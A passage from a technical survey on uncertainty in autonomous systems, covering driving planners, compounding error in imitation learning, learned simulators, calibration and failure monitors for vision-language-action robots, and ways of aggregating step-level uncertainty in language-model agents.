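| Constant velocity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 3.87 m | 1,720 |

HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ at eight seconds is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the result doesn't show that passing class probabilities to later modules improves driving, because nuPlan has no class probabilities and HAICU ran without them. Training with class probabilities on another dataset may have improved HAICU's forecasts, but two separately trained networks can differ for many reasons.

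The results only partly support Shah and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of the whole forecast distribution matters more to this kind of planner than the accuracy of the predicted positions. In support, HAICU drove better than Trajectron++ despite predicting positions less accurately. But the constant-velocity baseline also drove better than Trajectron++, and not much worse than HAICU, even though its likelihood was very poor because it used a fixed error range of 0.14 m even for eight-second forecasts. HAICU also wasn't better calibrated than Trajectron++ by every measure, since both had an ECE of 0.13 at eight seconds.

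In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues multiplied every forecast covariance by a constant before the planner used it. Multiplying by 4 doubles the planner's margin, and dividing by 4 halves it.

| Covariance multiplied by | HAICU driving score | HAICU progress | HAICU time to collision | Trajectron++ driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 2.27 s | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 2.35 s | 0.58 |
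| 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 2.27 s | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 3.19 s | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.83 s | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.83 s | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 2.37 s | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 2.04 s | 0.47 |

Progress is the distance covered as a share of what an expert driver covered. Large covariances lowered the driving score with both networks and showed no sign of improving safety. HAICU's time to collision was longest with the original covariances, although these times are noisy, with standard errors of about 0.7 to 0.9 seconds.

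Shrinking the covariances to a third of their size raised HAICU's score from 0.73 to 0.77, which Shah and colleagues take as evidence that its forecasts were too cautious. I'm wary of that conclusion because what appears to be the same unscaled system scored 0.79 in the main test and 0.73 in this one. They also call Trajectron++'s response to scaling erratic, but its score fell fairly steadily as the covariances grew.

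Trajectron++ did not come close to HAICU with any scaling. In one scene, it failed to predict that a car behind might turn right, so the planner left that direction unprotected, and a wider margin around the wrong path would have helped little.

### Uncertainty that would change the plan

Scaling treats all uncertainty alike, but much of it has no bearing on what the car should do. A blurred shape far from the road might be a bin or a post, and the car should drive the same way in either case. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, turned this idea into a calculation in October 2026. Their system, SIGMA, can ask a large vision-language model in the cloud about a scene. The model recognises more objects than the car's own software but takes longer. *Expected planning gain* (EPG) estimates how much the answer would improve the plan:

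EPG = average of (J₀ − J(ξ)) / J₀

J₀ is the cost of the best plan when the planner enlarges every obstacle to allow for errors in its position. J(ξ) is the cost of the best plan if the obstacles are at positions ξ. The cost rises when the car leaves its intended path, uses more steering or throttle, or changes them abruptly. SIGMA samples many possible positions from the detector's error ranges, works out a plan for each, and averages the savings compared with J₀. It then subtracts the costs of the call and the delay. If the result exceeds a threshold and the answer should arrive before the car reaches the obstacle, SIGMA contacts the cloud.

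Suppose a box lies near the lane, and a plan that allows for its position error has a cost of 100. The box has a 60% chance of being far enough away to allow a plan with a cost of 60, which is 40% lower, and a 40% chance of leaving the cost at 100. The EPG is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.24. If the call and the delay together count for 0.10, the net gain is 0.14. A box in a field might have the same position error, but its EPG would be zero.

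Chen and colleagues tested SIGMA in CARLA, a driving simulator. On a 110-metre route with four unfamiliar objects, SIGMA called the cloud twice and finished in 22.4 seconds on average. A car that called the cloud every five seconds made four calls and took 24.1 seconds, and a car without the cloud took 25.9. At a crossroads with a slow truck, SIGMA took 17.3 seconds instead of 23.4, because an extra call led it to overtake.

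SIGMA's benefit depended on how many unfamiliar objects were in the scene. In a set of slower runs with one or none, the fixed schedule was slightly faster. With two, SIGMA was faster and succeeded in about two more runs out of 30, a gain of over 6%.

These tests do not prove the main claim, because the systems used for comparison either called the cloud on a timer or never called it. A more informative comparison would be with a system that calls the cloud whenever the detector is unsure, the approach Chen and colleagues want to replace.

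EPG can also overlook important uncertainty. The samples vary the objects' positions, but the cloud model mostly identifies what the objects are. EPG can't sample positions for objects that the detector missed. Even when the detector found unfamiliar objects in a test set, it failed to flag 39% of them as doubtful.

The calculation also treats the position errors of different objects as independent. Suppose the car has to pass between two cones, and each cone's sideways position is uncertain by 0.3 m. If the errors are independent, the width of the gap is uncertain by 0.42 m. If the errors instead come from a misaligned camera that shifts both cones equally, the car gets the width right but misplaces the gap.

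### Separate modules or one network

An end-to-end system trains perception, prediction and planning together, sometimes as one network that runs from the sensors to the steering. Its parts can exchange learned features (long lists of numbers) instead of boxes and labels. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues describe several advantages: faint evidence of a pedestrian can reach the planner because there is no cutoff between modules, training can improve perception where it matters most for driving, and engineers don't have to label every intermediate result. Some systems skip tracking altogether, which prevents mix-ups between people but makes it harder to keep a consistent record of each person over a long period.

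The same survey also presents the case for modules. Boxes and paths have a clear meaning, so engineers can test each module separately, add rules about collisions and lanes, and replace one part without retraining the rest. Learned features are harder to interpret and usually require more data and computing power. Ivanovic and colleagues object that end-to-end systems carry uncertainty about an object's position only implicitly, so engineers can't easily test how the car would react if that uncertainty were larger. After the Tempe crash, investigators could reconstruct which labels the system had used and which paths it had predicted from them. This would have been much harder if the modules had exchanged only learned features.

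Keeping the information doesn't guarantee that the planner will allow for its uncertainty. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, argue that current end-to-end planners still treat perception as fully reliable. Their own system uses cameras to build an overhead map in which every pixel has a probability p of being drivable. The network also learns how noisy its scores for each pixel are, and averages over that noise to get p. It then gives the pixel a safety score:

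S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

H is the entropy of p, which is 0 when the network is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. A pixel with a p of 0.99 scores 0.95, one with 0.9 scores 0.71, and one with 0.6 scores 0.50. Each candidate path gets the score of its lowest-scoring pixel, and the planner favours paths with high scores. An engineer can use the map to find the pixel that gave a path its low score.

The map still can't show why a pixel is uncertain. H depends only on p, so rain on the camera and a road surface missing from the training data could produce the same score. Ryu and colleagues model only aleatoric uncertainty and leave epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned, to future work.

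They measured the contribution of each part on a set of difficult and safety-critical scenes, where recorded human driving scores 89.7:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Camera network without the map | 59.7 |
| With the map, ignoring uncertainty | 66.6 |
| With the map and its uncertainty | 69.2 |
| With lane-following training as well | 69.7 |
| DiffusionDrive, an earlier planner with cameras and laser | 66.2 |

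The map itself added about 7 points, and including its uncertainty added another 2.6. Other road users in this benchmark don't react to the car, so it is unclear whether including the uncertainty would still add 2.6 points in a closed loop.

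## When an error changes what the system sees next

A mistake can take a self-driving car into a scene that its training data never covered, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this *compounding error* and have studied it most closely in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert's demonstrations.

### Copying an expert

Suppose a network learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no views from the edge. One small steering error takes the network to the edge, where it has almost no examples to copy. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total error can grow with the square of the length of the run.

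Suppose a run has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, with 1 for a step spent off the road. Let εₜ be the chance that the network's action at step t differs from the expert's, measured in the situations that the expert meets, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the run. Until its first deviation, the network sees exactly what the expert would have seen, so the chance that the first deviation comes at step t is at most εₜ. After that, the training data put no limit on the damage, and all T − t + 1 remaining steps may cost 1. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

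Σ εₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σ εₜ = T²ε

For 100 steps and an average error rate of 0.1%, the limit is an average of 10 lost steps per run. If each deviation spoiled only its own step, the average would be 0.1. A network can reach the limit by making all its errors at the first step, so that it deviates there in 10% of runs and loses all 100 steps in each of them. If the error rate is 0.1% at every step, the average is about 5 lost steps.

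*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a similar example from sequence prediction. Given the correct previous symbol, a predictor gets the next one wrong 0.1% of the time. If it relies on its own previous output, the paper's formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps instead of 0.1. One slip can make every later symbol wrong until a second slip reverses it.

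### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The network first trains on ordinary demonstrations and then drives by itself. For each situation the network reached, the expert records the action the expert would have taken. The network retrains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. The data soon include views from the edge of the lane, labeled with how to steer back.

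To see why this helps, suppose the network controls the first t steps of a run and the expert controls the rest. Giving the network one more step matters only if it picks a different action from the expert's there, which happens with an average probability of ε. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. Handing all T steps to the network, one at a time, adds at most uTε to the expected total cost.

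If the expert can always undo a mistake with an added loss of 3, the limit for 100 steps at a 0.1% error rate is 0.3 instead of 10. If one mistake can send the car off a cliff, the added loss, u, is 100 and the limit is 10 again.

The comparison slightly favors DAgger, because its ε refers to the situations the network itself reaches, where a rate of 0.1% may be harder to achieve. The guarantee requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to u × T, and it adds a constant that could exceed 0.3 on a run this short. The expert must also be available throughout training, which is often expensive with a human expert and a real robot.

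### When demonstrations are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that ordinary imitation can often avoid the penalty for long runs without an expert on call. The network has to train on the log loss, which rewards it for assigning a high probability to the expert's actions. Language models learn to predict text in the same way. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability 1 − δ the expected extra cost is at most

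8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and R is the range of possible scores for a whole run. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula. If a run either passes or fails (R = 1), then a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and a δ of 5% give a limit of 1.4 percentage points, whether the run has 100 steps or 1,000.

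The proof counts runs with a deviation instead of wrong steps. The network and the expert see the same situations until their first disagreement, so the share of runs with any disagreement is the same whichever of them is driving. If that share is 0.1%, a 100-step run loses at most 0.1 steps on average. This is compatible with the quadratic bound, because an error rate of 0.1% per step could mean one deviation in 10% of runs, where the average loss can approach 10 steps, or 100 deviations in 0.1% of runs, where it is at most 0.1 steps.

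The result depends on three conditions:

- One of the candidate policies must match the expert.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step. If each step has its own, |Π| grows with the length of the run and the penalty returns.
- The expert must be deterministic. If it acts partly at random and every step has its own cost, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the run's length.

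If every step has its own cost, R grows with the length of the run, so the limit grows in proportion to length even when all three hold. Foster and colleagues scaled the scores to remove this effect in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that longer runs did not widen the gap between the network and the expert.

### Actions that are never exactly right

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a network might come within a hundredth of a degree of the expert every time and never match it exactly. Its error rate would be 100% if counted as matches and mismatches, which makes the bounds above useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that counting errors differently is not enough to solve the problem. For some control problems, the error in operation is at least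 proportional to the training error times 1.05ᵀ, up to a ceiling.

An error of 1 mm that grew by 5% per step would reach about 13 cm after 100 steps and about 17 m after 200.

This can happen even when the machine is stable (disturbances die out by themselves) and remains stable under the expert's control. The proof uses two possible machines, each with its own expert. The demonstrations are too limited to reveal which machine the learner has, and each expert's corrections steady its own machine but would destabilise the other. Any smooth policy the learner derives from the demonstrations will therefore do badly on one of the two machines. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

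The theorem covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state, ignore earlier states, and add either no randomness or the same randomness everywhere. Some popular methods in robotics don't meet these conditions. With *action chunking*, the robot commits to several actions before it takes another observation. A diffusion policy generates actions by gradually removing noise, so its randomness can differ between states. In the simulation, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary imitation, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. More varied demonstrations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both chunking and varied demonstrations. But if the machine itself may be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential error growth.

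These are worst cases. The walking robot of Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, and it showed no penalty for longer runs.

| Method | Assumptions | Extra cost over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | Wrong in 0.1% of the expert's situations | At most 10 |
| DAgger | Wrong in 0.1% of its own situations, and the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 3 | At most 0.3, plus a constant |
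| Copying with the log loss | Deviates in 0.1% of runs, which is achievable if a shared-parameter policy can match a deterministic expert | At most 0.1 |
| Copying continuous actions | Smooth policy, unknown machine, demonstrations only | In the worst case, training error grows about 130-fold |

### Rolling a learned simulator forward

A robot can predict the results of actions without trying them for real by using a learned simulator, also known as a dynamics model or world model. This network takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. To look further ahead, the software feeds each prediction back in as the next input, producing a chain of predictions called a *rollout*. Errors compound in a rollout too, because a slightly wrong prediction may be a state that the simulator never saw in training.

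Suppose each prediction adds 1 cm of error and existing errors grow by 5% per step. The error is 5.5 cm after five steps and 26 m after 100. Twenty rollouts of five steps, each starting from a state the real robot has visited, also provide 100 predicted steps, but none is off by more than 5.5 cm. Janner and colleagues built a training method on this idea in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). But a five-step rollout can't reveal a fall at step 30, so the robot needs another way to estimate long-term consequences.

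*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a planner that also carries uncertainty through the rollout. PETS trains five networks, each on a different random resampling of the same data. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents randomness in the environment, while disagreement among the networks represents uncertainty from limited data.

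To evaluate a sequence of actions, PETS simulates 20 copies of the robot, called particles. One of the networks generates each particle's next state at every step of the rollout. PETS averages the reward over the particles, carries out only the first action of the sequence with the highest average, and then plans again.

Chua and colleagues tried two ways to assign networks to particles. TS1 picks a random network for each particle at every step, while TS∞ keeps the same network for a particle's whole rollout. If one network predicts a slippery floor and another a dry one, a particle under TS1 may slip at one step and grip at the next, although the real floor stays the same. TS1 therefore treats uncertainty about the floor as randomness that changes at every step, while TS∞ preserves the disagreement between networks throughout the rollout. TS∞ also lets the planner separate aleatoric uncertainty,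 which is the spread among particles that share a network, from epistemic uncertainty, which is the spread between the networks' averages.

### One slippery floor

Suppose a robot plans to take ten steps and estimates a 20% chance that the floor is slippery. It will slip at every step if the floor is slippery and never slip otherwise.

| | New draw at every step | One unknown floor |
|---|---|---|
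| Chance of no slip in ten steps | 0.8¹⁰ = 11% | 80% |
| Expected number of slips | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 1.3 | 4 |
| Chance of a slip at step 2 after a clean step 1 | 20% | 0% |

Redrawing greatly understates the chance of a flawless crossing, and it also understates the chance of ten slips in a row. The expected number of slips doesn't change, so a planner that only adds up a fixed penalty per slip would make the same choice either way.

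This may be one reason why the propagation method made only a minor difference in the experiments of Chua and colleagues, which included balancing a pole and making a simulated cheetah run. PETS maximises the average of summed rewards and replans after every action. The type of network mattered more. Five networks with variances did best on every task except pole balancing, and a single network without a variance did worst. A task that a single error can ruin would be a harder test of redrawing.

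### Forecasts that cover several steps together

Both columns of the floor table give the same *marginal* forecast, a 20% chance of a slip at each step taken separately. Their *joint* forecasts for all ten steps differ, which can lead to different decisions.

Suppose the robot has to carry a glass across the floor. Any slip breaks the glass, which carries a penalty of 100, while a carpeted detour carries a penalty of 30. If the robot treats each step as a new draw, it calculates an expected penalty of 89 for crossing and takes the detour. If it treats the floor as one unknown shared by every step, the expected penalty for crossing is 20. In that case, it can do better than either route by first taking one step without the glass, for a penalty of 1, and using the detour only if it slips. The expected penalty of that plan is 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 7. A robot that redraws the floor at every step would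 have no reason to run the test, because it would treat the result as irrelevant to the next step.

Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, make the same point with a choice among several actions, which we can picture as slot machine levers. All but one of the levers pay out at random half the time. The last one either always pays or never does, with equal odds. Every lever has a 50% chance of paying on the next pull, so a system with only marginal forecasts can't tell them apart. The best plan is to pull the last lever first, then keep pulling it if it pays and switch to another if it doesn't. Over 100 pulls, this plan averages about 75 payouts, compared with 50 from pulling levers at random.

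Joint forecasts also matter for a single decision with several parts. In another of their examples, a service recommends two films to a customer whose taste it doesn't know. Two of the films each have a 62% chance of pleasing the customer, and two others each have a 50% chance. Recommending the two with the highest chances leaves a 13.5% risk that the customer dislikes both. But each type of customer almost certainly likes exactly one of the 50% films, so a customer who is recommended that pair will almost certainly like one of them.

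Wen and colleagues also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a decision based on an imperfect joint forecast loses at most √(2d) in expected reward. Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the best one possible given the data. In the floor example, if it is correct to treat the floor as one unknown, the redrawn forecast has a divergence of 0 for any single step but about 4.5 for all ten together. The bound for all ten steps is then about 3, which is uninformative because the robot can lose at most 1.

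A test of single predictions would miss this fault. For this reason, *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark for uncertainty in neural networks, tests forecasts of ten outcomes together. It found clear differences between methods on these joint forecasts.

### Confidence in vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands for a robot. It learns largely from demonstrations, so compounding error is a risk. Some VLA models choose each movement from a fixed list of tokens, much as a language model chooses words. The probabilities of the chosen tokens provide a ready-made measure of confidence in the next movement, but not in the whole task.

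In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested whether a model's confidence before the robot moves predicts whether the run will succeed. They measured this confidence as the average probability of the model's chosen tokens. They tested OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated chores for a robot arm. Including compressed versions of OpenVLA, this gave 22 combinations of model and task suite, with 500 runs each.

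The table shows four of the 22 combinations. The last column gives the Brier score of a forecaster who assigns every run the suite's actual success rate.

| Model and task suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
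| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

The constant forecast has the better Brier score in all 22 combinations. It has the advantage of being given the success rate in advance, but raw token probabilities are still a poor measure of confidence in a run. A high success rate doesn't guarantee good calibration either. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of its Spatial runs, so its large error must come mostly from underconfidence.

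The best rule for aggregating the tokens varied by model. On average, taking the arithmetic mean gave the lowest ECE, at 0.137, and taking the minimum gave the highest, at 0.270. Taking the maximum gave 0.148, almost exactly what a robot would score by always reporting 100% confidence.

Zollo and Zemel found that some of the calibration error came from the wording of the instruction. When they averaged OpenVLA's confidence over 20 rewordings, its expected calibration error (ECE) on the Spatial suite fell from 0.088 to 0.053. The same method barely helped UniVLA, whose ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.157.

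OpenVLA's calibration improved until about halfway through the robot's run, then levelled off or got worse. Late in a failed run, the model may assign high confidence to its next movement even though the task has already failed. Averaging confidence over all the steps so far separated successes from failures better, but the averages were still far too high for the runs most likely to fail.

In one run, the robot's confidence fell sharply before it knocked over a wine bottle, so a rule that stopped it at low confidence could have prevented the accident. The same rule would have interrupted another run that went on to succeed. Zollo and Zemel also measured progress as a share of the run's final length, which a working robot can't know in advance. They tested only in simulation, on tasks similar to the models' training data.

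### Failure alarms on unfamiliar tasks

Many newer VLA models generate continuous movements and have no token probabilities to read, so researchers have trained small monitors on the models' internal signals. *SAFE* (2025) learns from successful and failed runs to turn these signals into a failure score. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) looks for unusual internal features and for successive action chunks that disagree where they overlap, and it needs no examples of failure. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found that simple probes inside π0.5, an open VLA model, matched or beat monitors that use a separate vision-language model.

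An alarm is most useful before the failure, but many earlier evaluations ignored when the alarm came. For *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues collected 3,180 runs by two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, and had Gemini mark the time of each failure from video. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, trains on only the part of each failed run before the failure, because later images show the result, such as a bowl already in the wrong place, and not what led up to it.

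They scored each monitor by the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Random alarms at the start of runs would score 20, because they would flag failures and successes at the same rate. The strongest of the earlier learned monitors was a version of *SAFE* with a memory of previous steps.

| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | *SAFE*, familiar tasks | *SAFE*, new tasks |
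|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 75.5 | 34.9 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 | 47.4 | 74.1 | 51.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new task | 67.9 | 40.2 | 64.6 | 40.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new combination | 67.0 | 47.0 | 64.7 | 41.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 67.8 | 39.0 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| Real robot | 47.6 | 25.8 | 44.5 | 25.1 |

On new tasks, VLA-TuG leads the other monitor by 13 points on LIBERO-10 with π0.5 but trails it by about 4 with GR00T. On LIBERO-X, its lead grows as the tasks become less familiar, from zero to about 9 points when the robot needs a new skill. But in every row, the drop from familiar to new tasks is larger than the difference between the two monitors. On new tasks with a real robot, neither monitor did much better than random alarms, although that test used only eight tasks.

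Guarantees also weaken on new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues chose alarm thresholds meant to limit both false alarms and missed failures. In four to seven of 14 training runs on LIBERO-X, depending on the target, the method certified no threshold. The thresholds it did certify met both limits every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, they met the false-alarm limit in 40% to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for two older calibration methods.

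The likelihood that an alarm is correct also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of failures and interrupts 20% of runs that would have succeeded. If half of all runs fail, 75% of its alarms are correct. If the robot improves until only 10% fail, just 25% are correct, even though the monitor is no worse.

In a few demonstrations, an alarm from VLA-TuG paused the robot in time for a correction. One simulated arm was about to drop a bowl into the wrong compartment of a dish drainer. A nudge towards the correct side returned it to a position from which the VLA model could finish the task. Podolinsky and colleagues did not measure how often such corrections work.

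## Adding up step-level uncertainty in language-model agents

The failure monitors for robots learn from a model's internal signals. Researchers studying text-based agents more often start with an uncertainty score for each step and combine the scores with a formula called an *aggregation rule*.

### Four ways to score a step

A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and assigns each one a probability. The *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) of a token with probability p is −ln p, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 for 0.99. Researchers usually average the NLL over the tokens in a step, so that long steps don't look uncertain merely because they are long. But the average can hide uncertainty about a single important token. Suppose the booking agent writes a 40-token database query for flights on 12 June, with a probability of 0.5 for the token that gives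 the day and 0.99 for each of the others. The average NLL is 0.027, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.97.

*Entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, whichever one it picks. Its formula, −Σ p ln p, gives zero if one token is certain and 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, if two are equally likely. Lin and colleagues note that a harmless formatting choice can make entropy jump.

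A third signal is agreement between samples. The software has the model write the same step ten times and compares the results. If six queries use 12 June and four use 19 June, the entropy over the dates is 0.67. A variant called semantic entropy first groups samples with the same meaning, so "12 June" and "June 12" don't count as disagreement.

The last option is to prompt the model for its own confidence. At each turn, Oh and colleagues asked it for the probability, from 0 to 1, that its current response or action was correct.

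| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the chosen tokens | None | Doubt about one word disappears in a long step |
| Entropy | Probabilities of other tokens too | None | Rises with harmless choices of wording |
| Agreement between samples | Text only | Several generations per step | Samples can all share one misconception |
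| Stated confidence | Text only | One short answer per step | No theory ties the number to a success rate |

Each of these weaknesses gets worse in an agent. Oh and colleagues point out that most frontier models don't consistently provide token probabilities. Sampling ten responses at each of 20 steps requires 200 generations. Stated confidence tends to become inflated as the context fills with old messages and noisy tool results, and it can be unclear what that confidence refers to. Lin and colleagues describe findings that an agent's confidence that it needs a tool can be too high while its confidence in its final answer is too low, or the reverse.

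### One weak step in five

Suppose an agent makes two bookings with five steps each. In the first, its confidence is 0.50 in the date and 0.95 in each of the four later steps. In the second, its confidence is 0.80 in every step. Which booking should the operators check?

| Aggregation rule | One weak step | Five middling steps | Booking to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.41 | 0.33 | Second |
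| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.80 | First |
| Mean | 0.86 | 0.80 | Second |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.80 | Second |
| Weighted average, 60% on the date | 0.68 | 0.80 | First |

Multiplying the step confidences gives the correct chance of overall success if every step has to succeed and each confidence is the true probability that its step succeeds, given that all earlier steps did. Adding up negative log-likelihoods (NLLs) is equivalent, since the five values of −ln p sum to −ln 0.41. The minimum confidence is correct if the other steps fail only when the weakest one does.

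The mean gives the expected share of steps that succeed, not the chance that the whole run succeeds. It also ignores length, so five steps at 95% and fifty steps at 95% get the same score. The last step's confidence is a good guide only if it reflects all the earlier steps. In the first booking it doesn't, because sending a confirmation is easy even when the date is wrong. A weighted average requires someone to know which steps matter.

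Oh and colleagues order several of these rules by size, with the sum of the step uncertainties at least as large as the largest single uncertainty, which is at least as large as any weighted average. This ordering holds within a run, but it doesn't determine how each rule ranks different runs, and an operator needs that ranking.

Users of process reward models face the same choice. Oh and colleagues credit Lightman and colleagues (2024) with proposing both the product and the minimum of the step scores as a solution's score. Both make sense for a model that judges single steps. But suppose the model instead estimates the probability that the solution will end correctly, and gives 0.6 after each of three steps. Its estimate for the solution is then 0.6, and multiplying the scores to get 0.22 counts the same risk three times.

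Another choice is whether to score the whole solution or only its key steps. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that weight answers by confidence. CISC uses the average token probability of the whole solution, while CER uses confidence at crucial intermediate steps. CISC is simpler, but small errors that don't change the answer affect its score more.

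In long searches, confidence at the last step may be the most useful for predicting whether the answer is correct. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked three families of uncertainty measures through deep-research tasks. Compared with the average over the first 70% of the run, confidence at the final step was 15 percentage points higher in runs with a correct answer and 6 points lower in runs with a wrong one. Confidence in the middle of a run was a poor predictor of failure, partly because an agent may struggle with one line of search, drop it and find the answer another way.

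### What the agent does and what comes back

All the signals so far describe the agent's own output. Oh and colleagues argue that a run also contains uncertainty about what users and tools will return, and they write the two separately:

U(run) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σ [U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)]

Aᵢ is the agent's action at step i, and Oᵢ is the reply. Eᵢ is the state of the environment, which includes the conversation log and a database that the agent sees only through its tools. The first term covers the task and the customer's opening request. If U is entropy, the formula is the chain rule for entropy, and it is exact under Lin and colleagues' model of a run. Most earlier methods keep only the action terms. Lin and colleagues note that these terms don't add up to the entropy of the actions, because each term depends on replies that the total leaves out.

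Including the replies creates a different problem, because a better agent can then have a higher total. Suppose a customer asks for a Friday flight and is equally likely to mean either of two Fridays. If the agent asks which one, the reply adds 1 bit of entropy and the agent books the right flight. An agent that always assumes the nearer Friday adds no entropy at this point but is wrong half the time.

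Oh and colleagues therefore suggest subtracting the information a reply gives about the original request whenever the agent asks a question or looks something up, provided the action has a basis in the conversation and the data. The first version of their paper, in February 2026, focused on this idea. The revised version presents it as a prototype and sketches a possible way to build it.

Estimating the reply terms is also hard. The agent's model can assign a probability to a customer's message, but only from its own predictions of what customers write. On τ²-bench, another language model plays the customer, so Oh and colleagues could compare the agent's estimates with the probabilities the simulated customer actually used, and they differed markedly. In many cases, a separate model prompted to act as an impartial observer gave closer estimates.

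They also tested three ordinary signals on 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks, with one attempt at each. They averaged each signal over the whole run:

| Model and domain | Success rate | AUROC of NLL | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
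| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Most of these results are close to chance. If about half of 114 runs fail, an AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of roughly 0.05. The correlations with success were statistically significant only for GPT-4.1 on telecom. Kimi-K2.5 failed only four telecom tasks, so one more failure would change the last row a lot.

The test used only averages, which dilute a single weak step, so the same signals might work better if combined another way. But some failed runs showed no such warning sign. In telecom, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

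### SAUP and its situational weights

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, tried to identify the steps that matter. SAUP, short for Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation, works on agents that alternate between a written thought, an action and an observation. It has four stages:

1. It calculates the average NLL of the thought and action at each step, Uᵢ.
2. A small language model trained on question answering estimates two distances. One is between the question and the run so far, and the other is between the agent's action and the observation that followed.
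3. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from visible signs, uses the distances to judge whether the agent is on the right path, moderately off it or far off it. It learns this from steps that people have labelled. Its output gives each step a weight, Wᵢ.
4. SAUP combines the N steps by taking a root mean square:

U = √((1/N) Σ (WᵢUᵢ)²)

Squaring gives large values more influence. With −ln p as each step's uncertainty and every weight set to 1, the booking with one weak step scores 0.31 and the one with five middling steps scores 0.22. A plain average of the same values reverses the order, giving 0.18 and 0.22.

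Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, all released in 2024, on three question-answering benchmarks. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, their results are:

| Score for the run | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best final-step measure in each combination | 0.648 |
| Plain average over steps | 0.653 |
| Root mean square, equal weights | 0.668 |
| More weight on later steps | 0.687 |
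| Weights from the two distances | 0.726 |
| Weights from the hidden Markov model | 0.735 |

Most of the improvement comes from the distances, which need no labelled steps, and the hidden Markov model adds only about 0.01. The distances measure whether the agent's text is still relevant to the question, so they add new information rather than just a better way to add up uncertainty. A score based on the distances alone would show how much the uncertainties contribute.

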